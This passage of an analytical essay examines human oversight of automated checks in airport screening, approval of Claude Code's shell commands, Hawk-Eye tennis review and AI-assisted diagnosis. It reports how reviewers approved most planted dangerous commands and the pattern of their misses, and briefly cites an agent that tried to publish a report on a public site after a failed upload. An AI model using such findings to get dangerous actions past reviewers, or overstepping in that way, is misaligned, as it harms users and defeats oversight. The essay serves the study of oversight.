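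Nobody seems to have published a trial in which undercover testers try to smuggle weapons through checkpoints with and without TIP. Such a trial would settle whether TIP helps with real threats. TIP scores can't, because screeners may learn to recognise the library's images. Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* reports that screeners failed to stop 95% of the dangerous items in undercover tests of the US system in 2015, although US airports had used TIP for years by then. But those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body searches, and the result might have been as bad or worse without TIP.

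### When the machine looks first

Explosive-detection machines have long cleared most checked bags, and screeners look mainly at the ones that set off an alarm. By 2025 many passenger checkpoints had CT scanners, which build a three-dimensional image and mark possible explosives, and manufacturers were selling software that also flags guns and knives. Part of the screener's job has therefore changed from finding threats to deciding whether an alarm is real.

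This makes the threats that only a person can catch even rarer. Suppose one bag in 100,000 contains a threat, and the software flags 90% of threats and 5% of harmless bags. About one flagged bag in 5,600 then contains a threat, compared with one unflagged bag in 950,000. Screeners who still check every bag will find almost no threats in the unflagged ones, and may well stop looking at them carefully. If the airport shows them only the flagged bags, nobody will catch the threats the software misses. Selective automation had the same drawback in the fact-checking experiment.

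An airport that wants screeners to catch threats the software misses would need to plant threats in images the software doesn't flag. If the software flags every planted gun, screeners will learn from TIP that an unmarked image is safe.

### Telling a motive problem from an attention problem

Both explanations predict more misses when threats are rare, so varying rarity alone can't distinguish them. In the human-last benchmark, the motive to check depends on the error rate multiplied by the overseer's stake, p × B. An experimenter could therefore make threats ten times rarer and finding one ten times more valuable, which would leave the motive unchanged and the best threshold nearly so. If people who understood the odds and the reward still missed more threats, weak incentives couldn't be the reason. Navalpakkam's experiment suggests that the larger reward would offset most of the effect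 of rarity, while Hadjipanayi and colleagues' results suggest that some of it would remain.

Eye tracking would also help. Screeners who are saving effort leave parts of the bag unexamined, and a large enough bonus should get them to look there. If they look straight at a gun and still don't recognise it, even with a large bonus at stake, they need better training or a clearer image.

If detection falls during a shift and recovers as soon as the airport announces a bonus, the screeners could have maintained their detection rate throughout the shift, but if it recovers only after a break, they probably couldn't have. An airport could test both bonuses and breaks with its existing TIP equipment, though it would need to plant threats that screeners hadn't seen before.

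## Developers approving a coding agent's commands

Programmers who use AI agents now do a job much like the airport screener's. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on its user's computer, and until August 2026 it normally needed the user's approval before running commands. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated check would take over most of these approvals. To support the change, the company published figures on how people had handled approval requests, along with an experiment in which 1,053 people each saw one planted dangerous command.

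### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approved 97% of the prompts. Anthropic thinks many of them were clicking by reflex, but if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect overseer would still approve about 99.9%. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93%. Rejections have fallen from 7% to 3%, perhaps because users became less careful or because the agent proposed fewer bad commands.

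Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. By mid-2026, 62% had turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at least once, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more. Some of them therefore seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

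Anthropic calls the underlying problem *approval fatigue*, meaning that after enough prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, a rival coding tool, gave the same reason for launching a similar check. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). About a third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved requests by default.

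### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also ran the automated check on the same commands.

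The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the check blocked 937 (89%). The testers' block rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That decline looks like approval fatigue, but it explains few of the misses. If every tester had done as well as those who saw the command early, they would have blocked about 179 commands and still approved 874. Most testers approved dangerous commands from the start. They may have picked up the habit in earlier work with agents, not cared, or not understood what the commands would do.

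The decline could also be a sensible response to experience. Suppose someone has no idea how common dangerous commands are, then sees n harmless ones in a row. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next one is dangerous is 1/(n + 2), which is 1 in 7 after five prompts and 1 in 52 after 50. In the human-last benchmark, the catch rate would then fall by a factor of about seven, whereas the testers' catch rate fell by a factor of three or four.

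Some of the decline may reflect who reached the later prompts, rather than a change in anyone's behaviour. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the planted command at random. If sessions lasted a fixed time, people who clicked quickly would have reached 50 prompts more often than careful readers, and would probably have missed the command wherever it appeared.

### What a person adds behind the machine

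The check caught far more than the testers did, but a person might still be useful in addition to it. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. The other figures in the table are derived from these.

| | Check blocked | Check let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
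| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through (about 5%). The check alone would have blocked 937 commands (89.0%), and the check and people together would have blocked 943 (89.6%).

If their errors had been independent, people would have blocked about 16 (13.6%) of those 116 commands. A shortfall this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if all the commands were different, but it is weaker evidence if many testers saw the same few commands.

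The errors were probably correlated because some dangerous commands look more dangerous than others. Suppose half of 1,000 dangerous commands are blatant and half are disguised. The check catches 99% of the blatant ones and 79% of the disguised ones, while a person catches 24% and 3%. Overall, the check catches 89% and the person 13.5%, much as in the experiment. The check misses 110 commands, and the person catches only about 4 of those because 105 are disguised. At the person's average rate, it would be about 15.

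A checker's average catch rate is therefore a poor guide to its value as a second layer. The extra share of dangerous commands that it catches is

P(machine misses) × P(person catches, given that the machine missed),

which here is 11.0% × 5.2%, or 0.6%. A second checker, human or machine, helps most when it is good at the cases the first one gets wrong, even if it is worse overall.

Even 6 may be an overestimate. Anthropic tested the check and the people separately, so no tester reviewed commands the check had already cleared. If the check came first, it would remove about nine in ten dangerous commands. The rest would be rarer and so easier to miss, and people might also try less hard because they were relying on the check. But someone who saw only a few doubtful commands a day might read them carefully.

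The second layer also takes time. If each session has 50 prompts and the user spends three seconds on each, the 6 extra catches would take about 44 hours of clicking, or about 7 hours each. But every session in the experiment contained a dangerous command. If only one in 100 does, each extra catch would take about 730 hours. That might be worth it for a company whose customer database is at risk, but probably not for someone building a personal website.

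### Would developers guard their own code better?

The testers had little reason to care, because they worked in an environment built for the study, on code that wasn't theirs, and losing it wouldn't have hurt them. In the human-last benchmark, an overseer with nothing to lose makes no effort. Approving might even have been reasonable, because a command that deletes everything does little damage in a throwaway environment. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But the study could also be biased the other way, since professional testers may be more careful than usual when they are being evaluated.

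Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the check blocked harmless commands in the experiment, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Anthropic was also justifying a change to its own product that lets the agent work longer without interruption. It did look at real use, where people's own code was at risk. Among sessions its safety system flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users chose which mode to use, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the system flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions but one in 300 automated sessions, serious harm would be more common in automated sessions overall.

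Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment independently. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant approvals don't keep people safe. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he notes that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

Three other experiments show people catching more than the testers did:

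- Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 unpaid volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent. Some saw a bare description of the action. Others saw a fuller prompt that repeated the user's original instructions and explained what the action would do in light of earlier steps.
- Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes did things they hadn't asked for.
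- Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers finished code from an agent, some of it with defects that the supplied tests didn't reveal.

| Who reviewed | Share of items that were bad | Bad items caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One command per session | 14% |
| Volunteers with a bare prompt | Half | 45% |
| Volunteers with the fuller prompt | Half | 76% |
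| People approving a simulated assistant's actions | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Programmers reviewing code | A third (hidden defects) | 39% |

The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but people can evidently do much better than 14% when bad items are common and there are few decisions to make, as in all three experiments. The volunteers took a median of 16 seconds per decision with the bare prompt and 33 with the fuller one. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts a day would take 55 minutes. The fuller prompt also made people slightly more suspicious, so they rejected 14% of legitimate requests instead of 8%.

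### Why people reject plans

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users rejected 39% of these plans. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people examine plans more closely than commands. That may be true, but the two percentages don't measure the same thing.

One difference is that a rejection may only be a request for changes. Anthropic's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, lists three ways to approve a plan and a "Keep planning" option, which sends the user's comments back for another round of planning. Someone who likes the plan but wants a different name for a file will choose that option. If Anthropic counts these requests as rejections, many rejections are ordinary editing.

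A plan also contains many decisions. If users object to 3% of decisions, the rate at which they reject commands, they will object to something in a 16-decision plan about 39% of the time. Grouping decisions into a plan could therefore be enough to produce the higher figure, even if users don't examine each decision more closely.

Taste probably matters too, since there are many acceptable ways to build a login page and the user may prefer a different one. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%) and that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands, though these may come up less often. Even among developers who carefully reviewed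 most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

There are still good reasons to involve people at the planning stage. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it explains what the agent intends to do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts show only a raw command on a single line. Changing a plan also takes little work, because the agent hasn't built anything yet. And the user knows things the agent can't, such as that the company is about to drop the supplier whose system the agent wants to connect to. A reviewer with separate information is less likely to repeat the agent's mistakes.

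But approving a plan doesn't make the agent's later commands safe. Anthropic describes a case in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Nobody would have found that step in the plan. A better test of scrutiny would be to plant a dangerous step in a plan and count how many people object to that step.

### Does approving steps make people worse at it?

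In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that the design of agents is to blame for poor oversight. Users have to pursue their own goal while monitoring an agent that produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Because most requests are routine, people fall back on quick judgments and find it hard to switch to careful reasoning when an unusual request arrives. Over months, they also get less practice at the work itself, which makes them less able to recognise a bad step.

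They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents will learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. Such summaries make users even less likely to look closely.

Anthropic's testers got worse within a session, but one session can't show that people lose skills, and the feedback loop is still a hypothesis. There is better evidence that the prompts are badly designed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do (some reports involved both). Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated reviewers with an assumed fatigue curve and found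 that asking them to review more actions eventually lets more dangerous ones through.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Their proposed remedies include taking breaks, rotating staff between tasks, having users write down their own view before seeing the agent's, and planting errors to see whether people notice them.

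The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that being reminded of an error may help only briefly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent's code had visibly failed in the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the true difference could be much smaller.

### Setting boundaries instead

Another response is to have people decide in advance what the agent may do instead of asking them to approve its steps. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend limits on what an agent may do without approval, so the two sides partly agree. Setting limits is a human-first arrangement because the person chooses the rule before the machine applies it, and it doesn't depend on anyone staying alert.

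Yan tested a version of this idea with 113 people. One group approved each of the simulated assistant's 18 actions. Another first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The rules group blocked a smaller share of the actions that went beyond their request, by about 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Yan initially assigned people at random but later recruited extra participants for the rules group only.

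The rules protected people so little because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People who were asked about every action approved only 40% of the same kinds of action. If the rule-writers had approved at that rate, they would have blocked about 61% of unrequested actions overall, close to the other group's 60%. Too many prompts can't be the reason, because the rule-writers saw 11 on average and the other group saw 18. Perhaps having written rules made them feel protected.

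The "never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions without anybody having to notice them, but people seem reluctant to commit to such rules. In this simulation, a "never" rule for private information would have stopped two unrequested actions and nothing the user needed, but only 10 of 35 people chose one. They couldn't know in advance what the rule would block, and a firm rule can easily block something useful, such as a refund that the user wanted the assistant to send.

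Boundaries also miss harm that builds up over several permitted steps. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a report and then asks to send the report to the auditor. The agent is allowed to create reports, and the auditor is an approved recipient, so simple rules about tools and recipients would let the invoices through. To stop this, a person or a machine has to keep track of what went into the report.

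## Tennis umpires before and after machine review

A developer who approves a coding agent's commands acts after the machine. Tennis officials have worked in both orders. From 2006, they called balls in or out, and players could then appeal to Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. Most big tournaments now let the cameras make the calls and keep an umpire in the chair as a backup. (The official names, according to the LTA's *Working with Electronic Line Calling* (2024), are "Review ELC" and "Live ELC".)

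Almog and colleagues studied tennis umpires' calls before and after Hawk-Eye review was introduced. The umpires' own calls did not get noticeably worse, which suggests that they weren't relying on the cameras to catch their errors. However, they started making different mistakes.

### Why tennis allows a clean comparison

To measure how review changes people's decisions, researchers need to know what those people decided before anyone corrected them, and whether they were right. Courts and hospitals often can't provide this information. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, for example, nobody finds out whether that person would have turned up for trial.

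A tennis ball is either in or out, and at some tournaments Hawk-Eye was already recording every bounce before players were allowed to challenge calls. Almog and colleagues could therefore judge umpires' calls by the same standard with and without review. Hawk-Eye's reported average error is 3.6 mm, and a ball is 67 mm wide. Umpires made their calls without seeing the system's answer, so they couldn't copy it.

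The researchers matched Hawk-Eye's records with records of players' challenges to recover the original call even when a challenge had reversed it, and they checked this method against match videos. The sample is 698 men's singles matches, with 109 from seven tournaments without review and 589 from 28 tournaments with it. They left out clay courts, where umpires can inspect the mark the ball leaves. Umpires almost never get easy balls wrong, so they concentrated on the 16,812 balls that landed within 100 mm of a line.

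Tournaments didn't adopt review at random, and seven is a small comparison group. But balls landed in similar places at similar speeds with and without review, and a leading official told Almog and colleagues that the pool of umpires, their training and their instructions hadn't changed much. When the researchers compared only events they had observed both with and without review, the change in umpires' mistakes was still sizeable, though less certain.

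### Fewer wrong "out" calls, more wrong "in" calls

These percentages come from the paper's raw counts for balls within 100 mm of a line.

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Balls in that umpires called out | 15.1% | 11.8% |
| Balls out that umpires called in | 12.4% | 13.2% |
| All wrong calls | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| Wrong calls left after players' challenges | 13.9% | 9.0% |

After adjusting for the ball's position and speed, the score and the match, Almog and colleagues estimate that review reduced umpires' own mistake rate by 1.1 percentage points, or about 8%. The standard error is 0.8 points, so the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 0.5. This is consistent with no change, but it makes a large drop in accuracy unlikely.

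The estimated improvement came from shots other than serves, where mistakes fell by 2.3 points (standard error 1.2), a change significant only at the 10% level. Mistakes on serves barely changed. A reasonable guess is that extra attention can't help umpires much with serves because they travel nearly twice as fast.

The results for the closest balls are clearer. When a ball landed up to 20 mm outside the line, umpires with review were 8.6 percentage points more likely to call it in by mistake. When it landed up to 20 mm inside the line, they were 4.1 points less likely to call it out by mistake. About half of these balls land on each side, so umpires made roughly two more mistakes per 100 of these calls. They seem to have offset this by making fewer mistakes on balls slightly further from the line.

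Umpires who wanted to avoid arguments had a reason to call doubtful balls in. If a player's shot lands just out during a rally, the umpire calls it in, and the opponent challenges successfully, the opponent wins the point. If the shot lands just in and the umpire calls it out, the call stops the rally, which can't be resumed when Hawk-Eye reverses the call. The umpire then has to judge whether the opponent could have returned the ball, and either award the point or order a replay. Either ruling can infuriate one of the players.

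Umpires changed their threshold for calling a ball out, in the same sense of "threshold" used for airport screeners. An earlier version of the paper found that, on the closest balls, umpires could distinguish in from out about as well as before but said "in" more often.

The change in umpires' calls also affects how much a review system is worth. If umpires had gone on making their old mistakes, challenges would have cut wrong calls from 13.9% to about 10.2%, but the actual figure was 9.0%. Almog and colleagues calculate that this justifies spending about 32% more on review than an estimate based on the old mistakes would, assuming that both kinds of mistake do equal harm and corrections cost nothing.

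But if an uncorrected wrong "in" call does more than about four times the harm of a wrong "out" call, the change in umpires' behaviour makes review less valuable than the buyer expected. Tennis probably has no such imbalance, but a hospital introducing machine review of scans might well have one, since missing a tumour is usually far worse than a false alarm.

### How much it hurts to be overruled

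Earlier versions of the paper included an attempt to measure how much umpires dislike being overruled, using a model in which attention takes effort. The November 2026 version omits the model.

In the model, an umpire gets 1 for a correct call and 0 for a wrong call that stands. Looking more carefully reduces the umpire's uncertainty about where the ball landed, at a cost of κ for each unit of uncertainty removed. If S is what the umpire loses by calling a ball out when it was in, the best level of attention satisfies

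ln[P(in | called in) / P(in | called out)] = S/κ.

The ratio on the left is 1 if the umpire guesses, and it rises as calls become more informative. Umpires therefore look more carefully when mistakes are worse for them or when looking is easier.

By the latest version's counts, 89.2% of the balls that umpires called in without review really were in, as were 17.2% of the balls they called out. The ratio is 5.2 and its logarithm is 1.64. S is 1 without review, so κ is about 0.61. With review, the percentages were 88.3% and 13.4%, which gives a ratio of 6.6 and a logarithm of 1.89. If looking was no harder than before, S must have risen to 0.61 × 1.89, or about 1.15. A wrong "out" call would then be 15% worse for the umpire, on average, than it was without review.

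Only calls that Hawk-Eye overturned could have become worse for the umpire, though, so each of those must have become much more than 15% worse. The earlier version of the paper reported that Hawk-Eye caught 44.9% of wrong "out" calls, and estimated that a caught mistake (D in the human-first benchmark) was 1.37 times as bad for the umpire as one that stood (B).

This is the source of the paper's 37% figure, which means that having a wrong "out" call overturned was 37% more unpleasant for an umpire than making a mistake had been before review. It doesn't mean that umpires tried 37% harder or made 37% fewer mistakes. For wrong "in" calls, the same method gave a D of 0.90 times B, which is not significantly different from 1.

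According to the model, umpires' desire to avoid embarrassment outweighed the temptation to leave mistakes for the machine to correct, but only on calls whose reversal tended to start an argument.

The 37% estimate is uncertain because its standard error is 12 points and it depends heavily on the catch rate. In the latest version's counts, Hawk-Eye corrected only 21.6% of wrong "out" calls. Using that rate in the example above gives 68% instead of 37%.

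The earlier calculation also seems to have mixed up two probabilities. It gave 84.9% as the share of balls called in that had landed in, but the counts show that umpires correctly called 84.9% of the balls that landed in. Correcting this alone lowers the estimate only to about 33%. All of these figures put D above B for wrong "out" calls, but the model assumes that any change in umpires' behaviour comes from how they feel about being overruled, so it can't be used to test whether that's the real reason.

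### Was it really embarrassment?

Reversals exposed umpires to embarrassment, because the stadium's big screen showed each one to the whole crowd. Umpires faced no formal penalty, and for the first couple of years Hawk-Eye data played no part in their evaluations. But umpires who perform well get more matches in the later rounds, so a run of public mistakes might have informally reduced an umpire's work. Television commentators could already see Hawk-Eye replays before review was introduced, so umpires without review still had some exposure, and the study may understate the effect of review.

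Another possibility is that umpires learned from the reversals. Without review, they called 52.0% of close balls in, although 54.7% were in. With review, both figures were 53.2%. An earlier version of the paper cites evidence that people see moving objects as slightly further along their path than they are, which would make some good balls look out. Hawk-Eye may have shown umpires that they had this bias. That version also found that the shift took more than a year to develop fully, which fits gradual learning at least as well as it fits embarrassment.

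Umpires' reactions within matches don't settle the question, because either embarrassment or learning could explain them. After Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, umpires were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call later close balls in than after it upheld one. After it reversed an "in" call, they were 6.7 points more likely to call later close balls out, though this could be chance (p = 0.08). If umpires particularly dreaded the arguments that follow a reversed "out" call, they should have reacted more strongly to those reversals. The estimated reaction was larger, but the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.36).

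Umpires who cared only about getting the right result should have leaned towards "in" as well, because a wrong "in" call is easier to put right. Players' challenges corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls, compared with 22% of wrong "out" calls. Suppose a correction undoes all of the harm from a wrong "in" call but only half of the harm from a wrong "out" call, because the call stopped the rally. If an uncorrected mistake does 1 unit of harm, the average harm is 0.66 for a wrong "in" call and 0.89 for a wrong "out" call. An umpire who felt no embarrassment should therefore call a ball in whenever there is at least a 43% chance that it was in.

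It's also unclear whose behaviour changed. Up to nine line judges and a chair umpire worked on each match, and the chair umpire could overrule the line judges. The data show only the crew's final call before any challenge. Perhaps chair umpires stopped overruling doubtful "in" calls once players could request a Hawk-Eye review, while the line judges carried on as before.

The study has a more basic limitation as a test of whether people slacken when a machine will catch their mistakes, because Hawk-Eye didn't catch most of the umpires' mistakes. Players had two or three challenges per set, which they kept if they were right, and they had to suspect a mistake before using one. Review corrected only 28% of wrong calls on close balls, so even an umpire who felt no embarrassment would have kept 72% of the original motive to be accurate. A machine that reviewed every call and caught nearly every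 mistake would tempt umpires to slacken much more.

Studies of other sports have produced mixed results. An earlier version of the paper cites a 2024 study by Margolin, Reimer and Schaupp, who found evidence that inexperienced football referees use real-time feedback as a safety net. In baseball, which introduced challenges to an automated strike zone in 2026, Michopoulos and colleagues found a result similar to the one in tennis: umpires shift their thresholds when one side pressures them more through challenges.

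### Wimbledon 2025, where the machine called first

Wimbledon used line judges with Hawk-Eye review from 2007 to 2024, then replaced the line judges with automatic calls. On 6 July 2025, during a Centre Court match between Sonay Kartal and Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova, someone accidentally switched the system off. Pavlyuchenkova was one point from leading 5–4 in the first set when a shot by Kartal landed clearly beyond the baseline, but there was no "out" call.

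The chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, could have called the ball out himself, according to *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system* (Fendrich, 2025), but he had the point replayed. Kartal won the game, though Pavlyuchenkova went on to win the set and the match. Television viewers could see that the ball was well out, but Wimbledon didn't let umpires use video replays, according to *Wimbledon announces change after line call controversy* (BBC Sport, 2025).

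Helwerth was evidently still watching the lines, although the incident looks like a lapse of attention. The system had already missed two balls in the same game, and he had called both himself without knowing that it was off, according to the club's statement in Gulf News' *Wimbledon apologises to Pavlyuchenkova and Kartal for line-call error*.

Sally Bolton, the club's chief executive, assumed that Helwerth hadn't seen the third ball properly, but Pavlyuchenkova said he told her after the match that he thought it was out. If she's right, he noticed the error but didn't trust his own judgement enough to act on it, and paying him to look harder wouldn't have helped.

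The new arrangement would also have made Helwerth's job harder even if he had tried as hard as ever. Each line judge had watched particular lines from beside the court, but now one person had to watch all of them from a chair. The two officials who should have told him the system was off didn't. The club had 50 operators monitoring 144 screens, yet the system was off for three points before anyone noticed.

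The club responded by removing operators' ability to switch off the ball tracking. That should prevent the same accident, but it doesn't help an umpire deal with other malfunctions. Two days later, the system registered a rally shot as a serve, and the umpire again had the point replayed, Reuters (2025) reported. In June 2026, a malfunction stopped play on every court in Wimbledon's qualifying competition, the second problem with the system that week, according to Reuters.

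For the 2026 tournament, the club introduced video review on six courts for umpires' judgement calls, such as whether a ball had bounced twice, and added scoreboard signals for "out" and "fault" calls (All England Lawn Tennis Club, *Celebrating 100 Days to Go Until The Championships 2026*, 2026). Players still can't challenge the automatic line calls (Reuters, *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology*, 2026). The scoreboard signals may not help much when the system is off. If they light up only for an "out" or a "fault", the umpire can't tell from them whether the system is off or has called the ball in. A light showing that the system is on would be more useful.

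The human-last benchmark predicts that people will check less when a machine almost never fails, but a single missed ball can't show that umpires now watch less carefully than they did when they called first. We also hear mostly about the failures that umpires don't catch. If Helwerth had called the third ball out too, people might never have found out that the system was off. To measure the effect, organisers could secretly suppress some automatic calls in practice matches, then compare how often chair umpires call those balls correctly with how often they call balls correctly when they know they have no machine.

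## Clinicians who judge before or after seeing the AI's answer

Tennis umpires had to make a call before the machine reviewed it. Doctors who use AI usually make the final decision, but a hospital can choose when they see the AI's answer. They can see it along with the scan, or record a diagnosis first and decide whether to revise it after seeing the AI's answer. Researchers call the second arrangement *cognitive forcing*, because doctors have to think about the case before they see the AI's answer.

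Seeing the AI's answer first might cause *anchoring*, where people stay too close to the first answer they see. A doctor who has just read "abnormal" may hear a murmur in an ambiguous heartbeat, or may save effort by listening less carefully. Judging first should reduce both problems, but it may make people reluctant to revise an answer they have committed to, even when the AI is right.

### A heart-sound AI that got worse and worse

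In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before hearing each recording. The other half classified each recording first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

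The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but chose its recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI. In the other three they did better than the AI, but worse than physicians did before seeing its recommendations.

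Judging first didn't help. In the last block, physicians who judged first gave the right final answer for 52% of recordings, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. This is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it makes a large benefit in that block unlikely. The effect of order varied significantly between blocks (p = 0.037).

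Physicians who judged before seeing the AI's answer had made the effort to reach their own. Their initial answers didn't get significantly less accurate as the AI got worse, so the harm came afterwards, when they gave up correct answers because the AI disagreed.

This would have been sensible if the AI had been as good as advertised. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time and the AI 96%, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the odds that the AI is the one that's right are

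(0.96 × 0.25) : (0.04 × 0.75), or 8 to 1.

The physician should then nearly always defer to the AI. But frequent disagreements should make the physician doubt the 96% figure. The number of disagreements to expect in each block can be calculated from the same assumptions.

| AI's accuracy | Expected disagreements in ten recordings |
|---|---|
| 96% (as advertised) | 2.7 |
| 90% | 3 |
| 60% | 4.5 |
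| 50% | 5 |
| 0% | 7.5 |

If the AI were 96% accurate, seven or more disagreements in ten would occur less than 1% of the time. People who write down their own answer first are best placed to notice so many disagreements, because they see every one. Yet only three physicians in each group mentioned the AI's declining reliability unprompted. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, eight of the 24 who judged first reported a decline, compared with ten of the 24 who didn't.

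In the group that judged first, physicians' confidence in their initial answers fell even though their accuracy didn't. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to question their own judgement before they questioned the AI.

Real malfunctions may be harder to spot, because they may be subtler or come and go. But a doctor with a patient in the room has other information to check the AI against, such as whether the patient is short of breath.

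### Vets who hardly ever changed their minds

An earlier experiment found the opposite problem. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment with the X-ray, and the other eight saw it only after recording their own findings. A red triangle marked any finding for which the AI's confidence was at least 60%.

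The triangles make it possible to measure anchoring. A finding at 61% is hardly more likely to be real than one at 59%, so any jump in the vets' answers at 60% is mostly a response to the triangle itself.

| AI's confidence in the finding | Vets who saw the AI first reported it | Vets who judged first reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59% (no triangle) | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% (triangle) | 48% | 40% |

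The triangle raised reports by 28 points among vets who saw it from the start and by 15 points among those who judged first. Across all flagged findings, the first group reported 71% and the second 65%. The difference came from findings that weren't critical for the animal's health. On critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%, perhaps because the vets examined those more carefully regardless of what the AI showed.

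Vets who judged first rarely revised their answers. They changed 70 of 10,560, which was about 5% of the cases where they and the AI disagreed. The AI was more accurate than they were overall, but only 52% of its flags were right, so a vet who had already looked for a fracture and found none had little reason to change the answer. The heart-sound physicians, who believed their AI was 96% accurate, had a much better reason to defer to it.

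The order hardly affected accuracy, which was 91% for vets who saw the AI's answer first and 90% for those who judged first. Accuracy is a poor measure here because only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a vet who reported nothing would have scored 93%. On the findings where experts agree most, seeing the AI's answer first helped slightly when the answer was right (96% accuracy against 94%) and hurt slightly when it was wrong (62% against 66%).

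Judging first didn't take longer either, so the times gave no sign that seeing the AI's answer first saved effort. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but people varied so much that a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

Fogliato and colleagues also found a drawback to judging first that accuracy doesn't measure. A disagreement with the AI is a useful warning only if somebody acts on it, but when vets who judged first reported something the AI hadn't flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% for those who had seen its assessment from the start.

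### A good first answer doesn't protect the last one

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with 150 members of the public, who read witness statements and rated a defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. In the third and last case, a fictitious AI gave a verdict opposite to the one the statements supported.

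Of the people who judged that case before seeing the AI's verdict, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards. This shows that a wrong verdict from an AI does harm, but not that judging first prevents the harm, because the first group hadn't yet seen the AI's error. Once they had seen it, only 43% gave the right final answer. The remaining six-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

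Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the AI's wrong verdict, but many others moved to "medium". An overseer can therefore reject an AI's answer and still be influenced by it.

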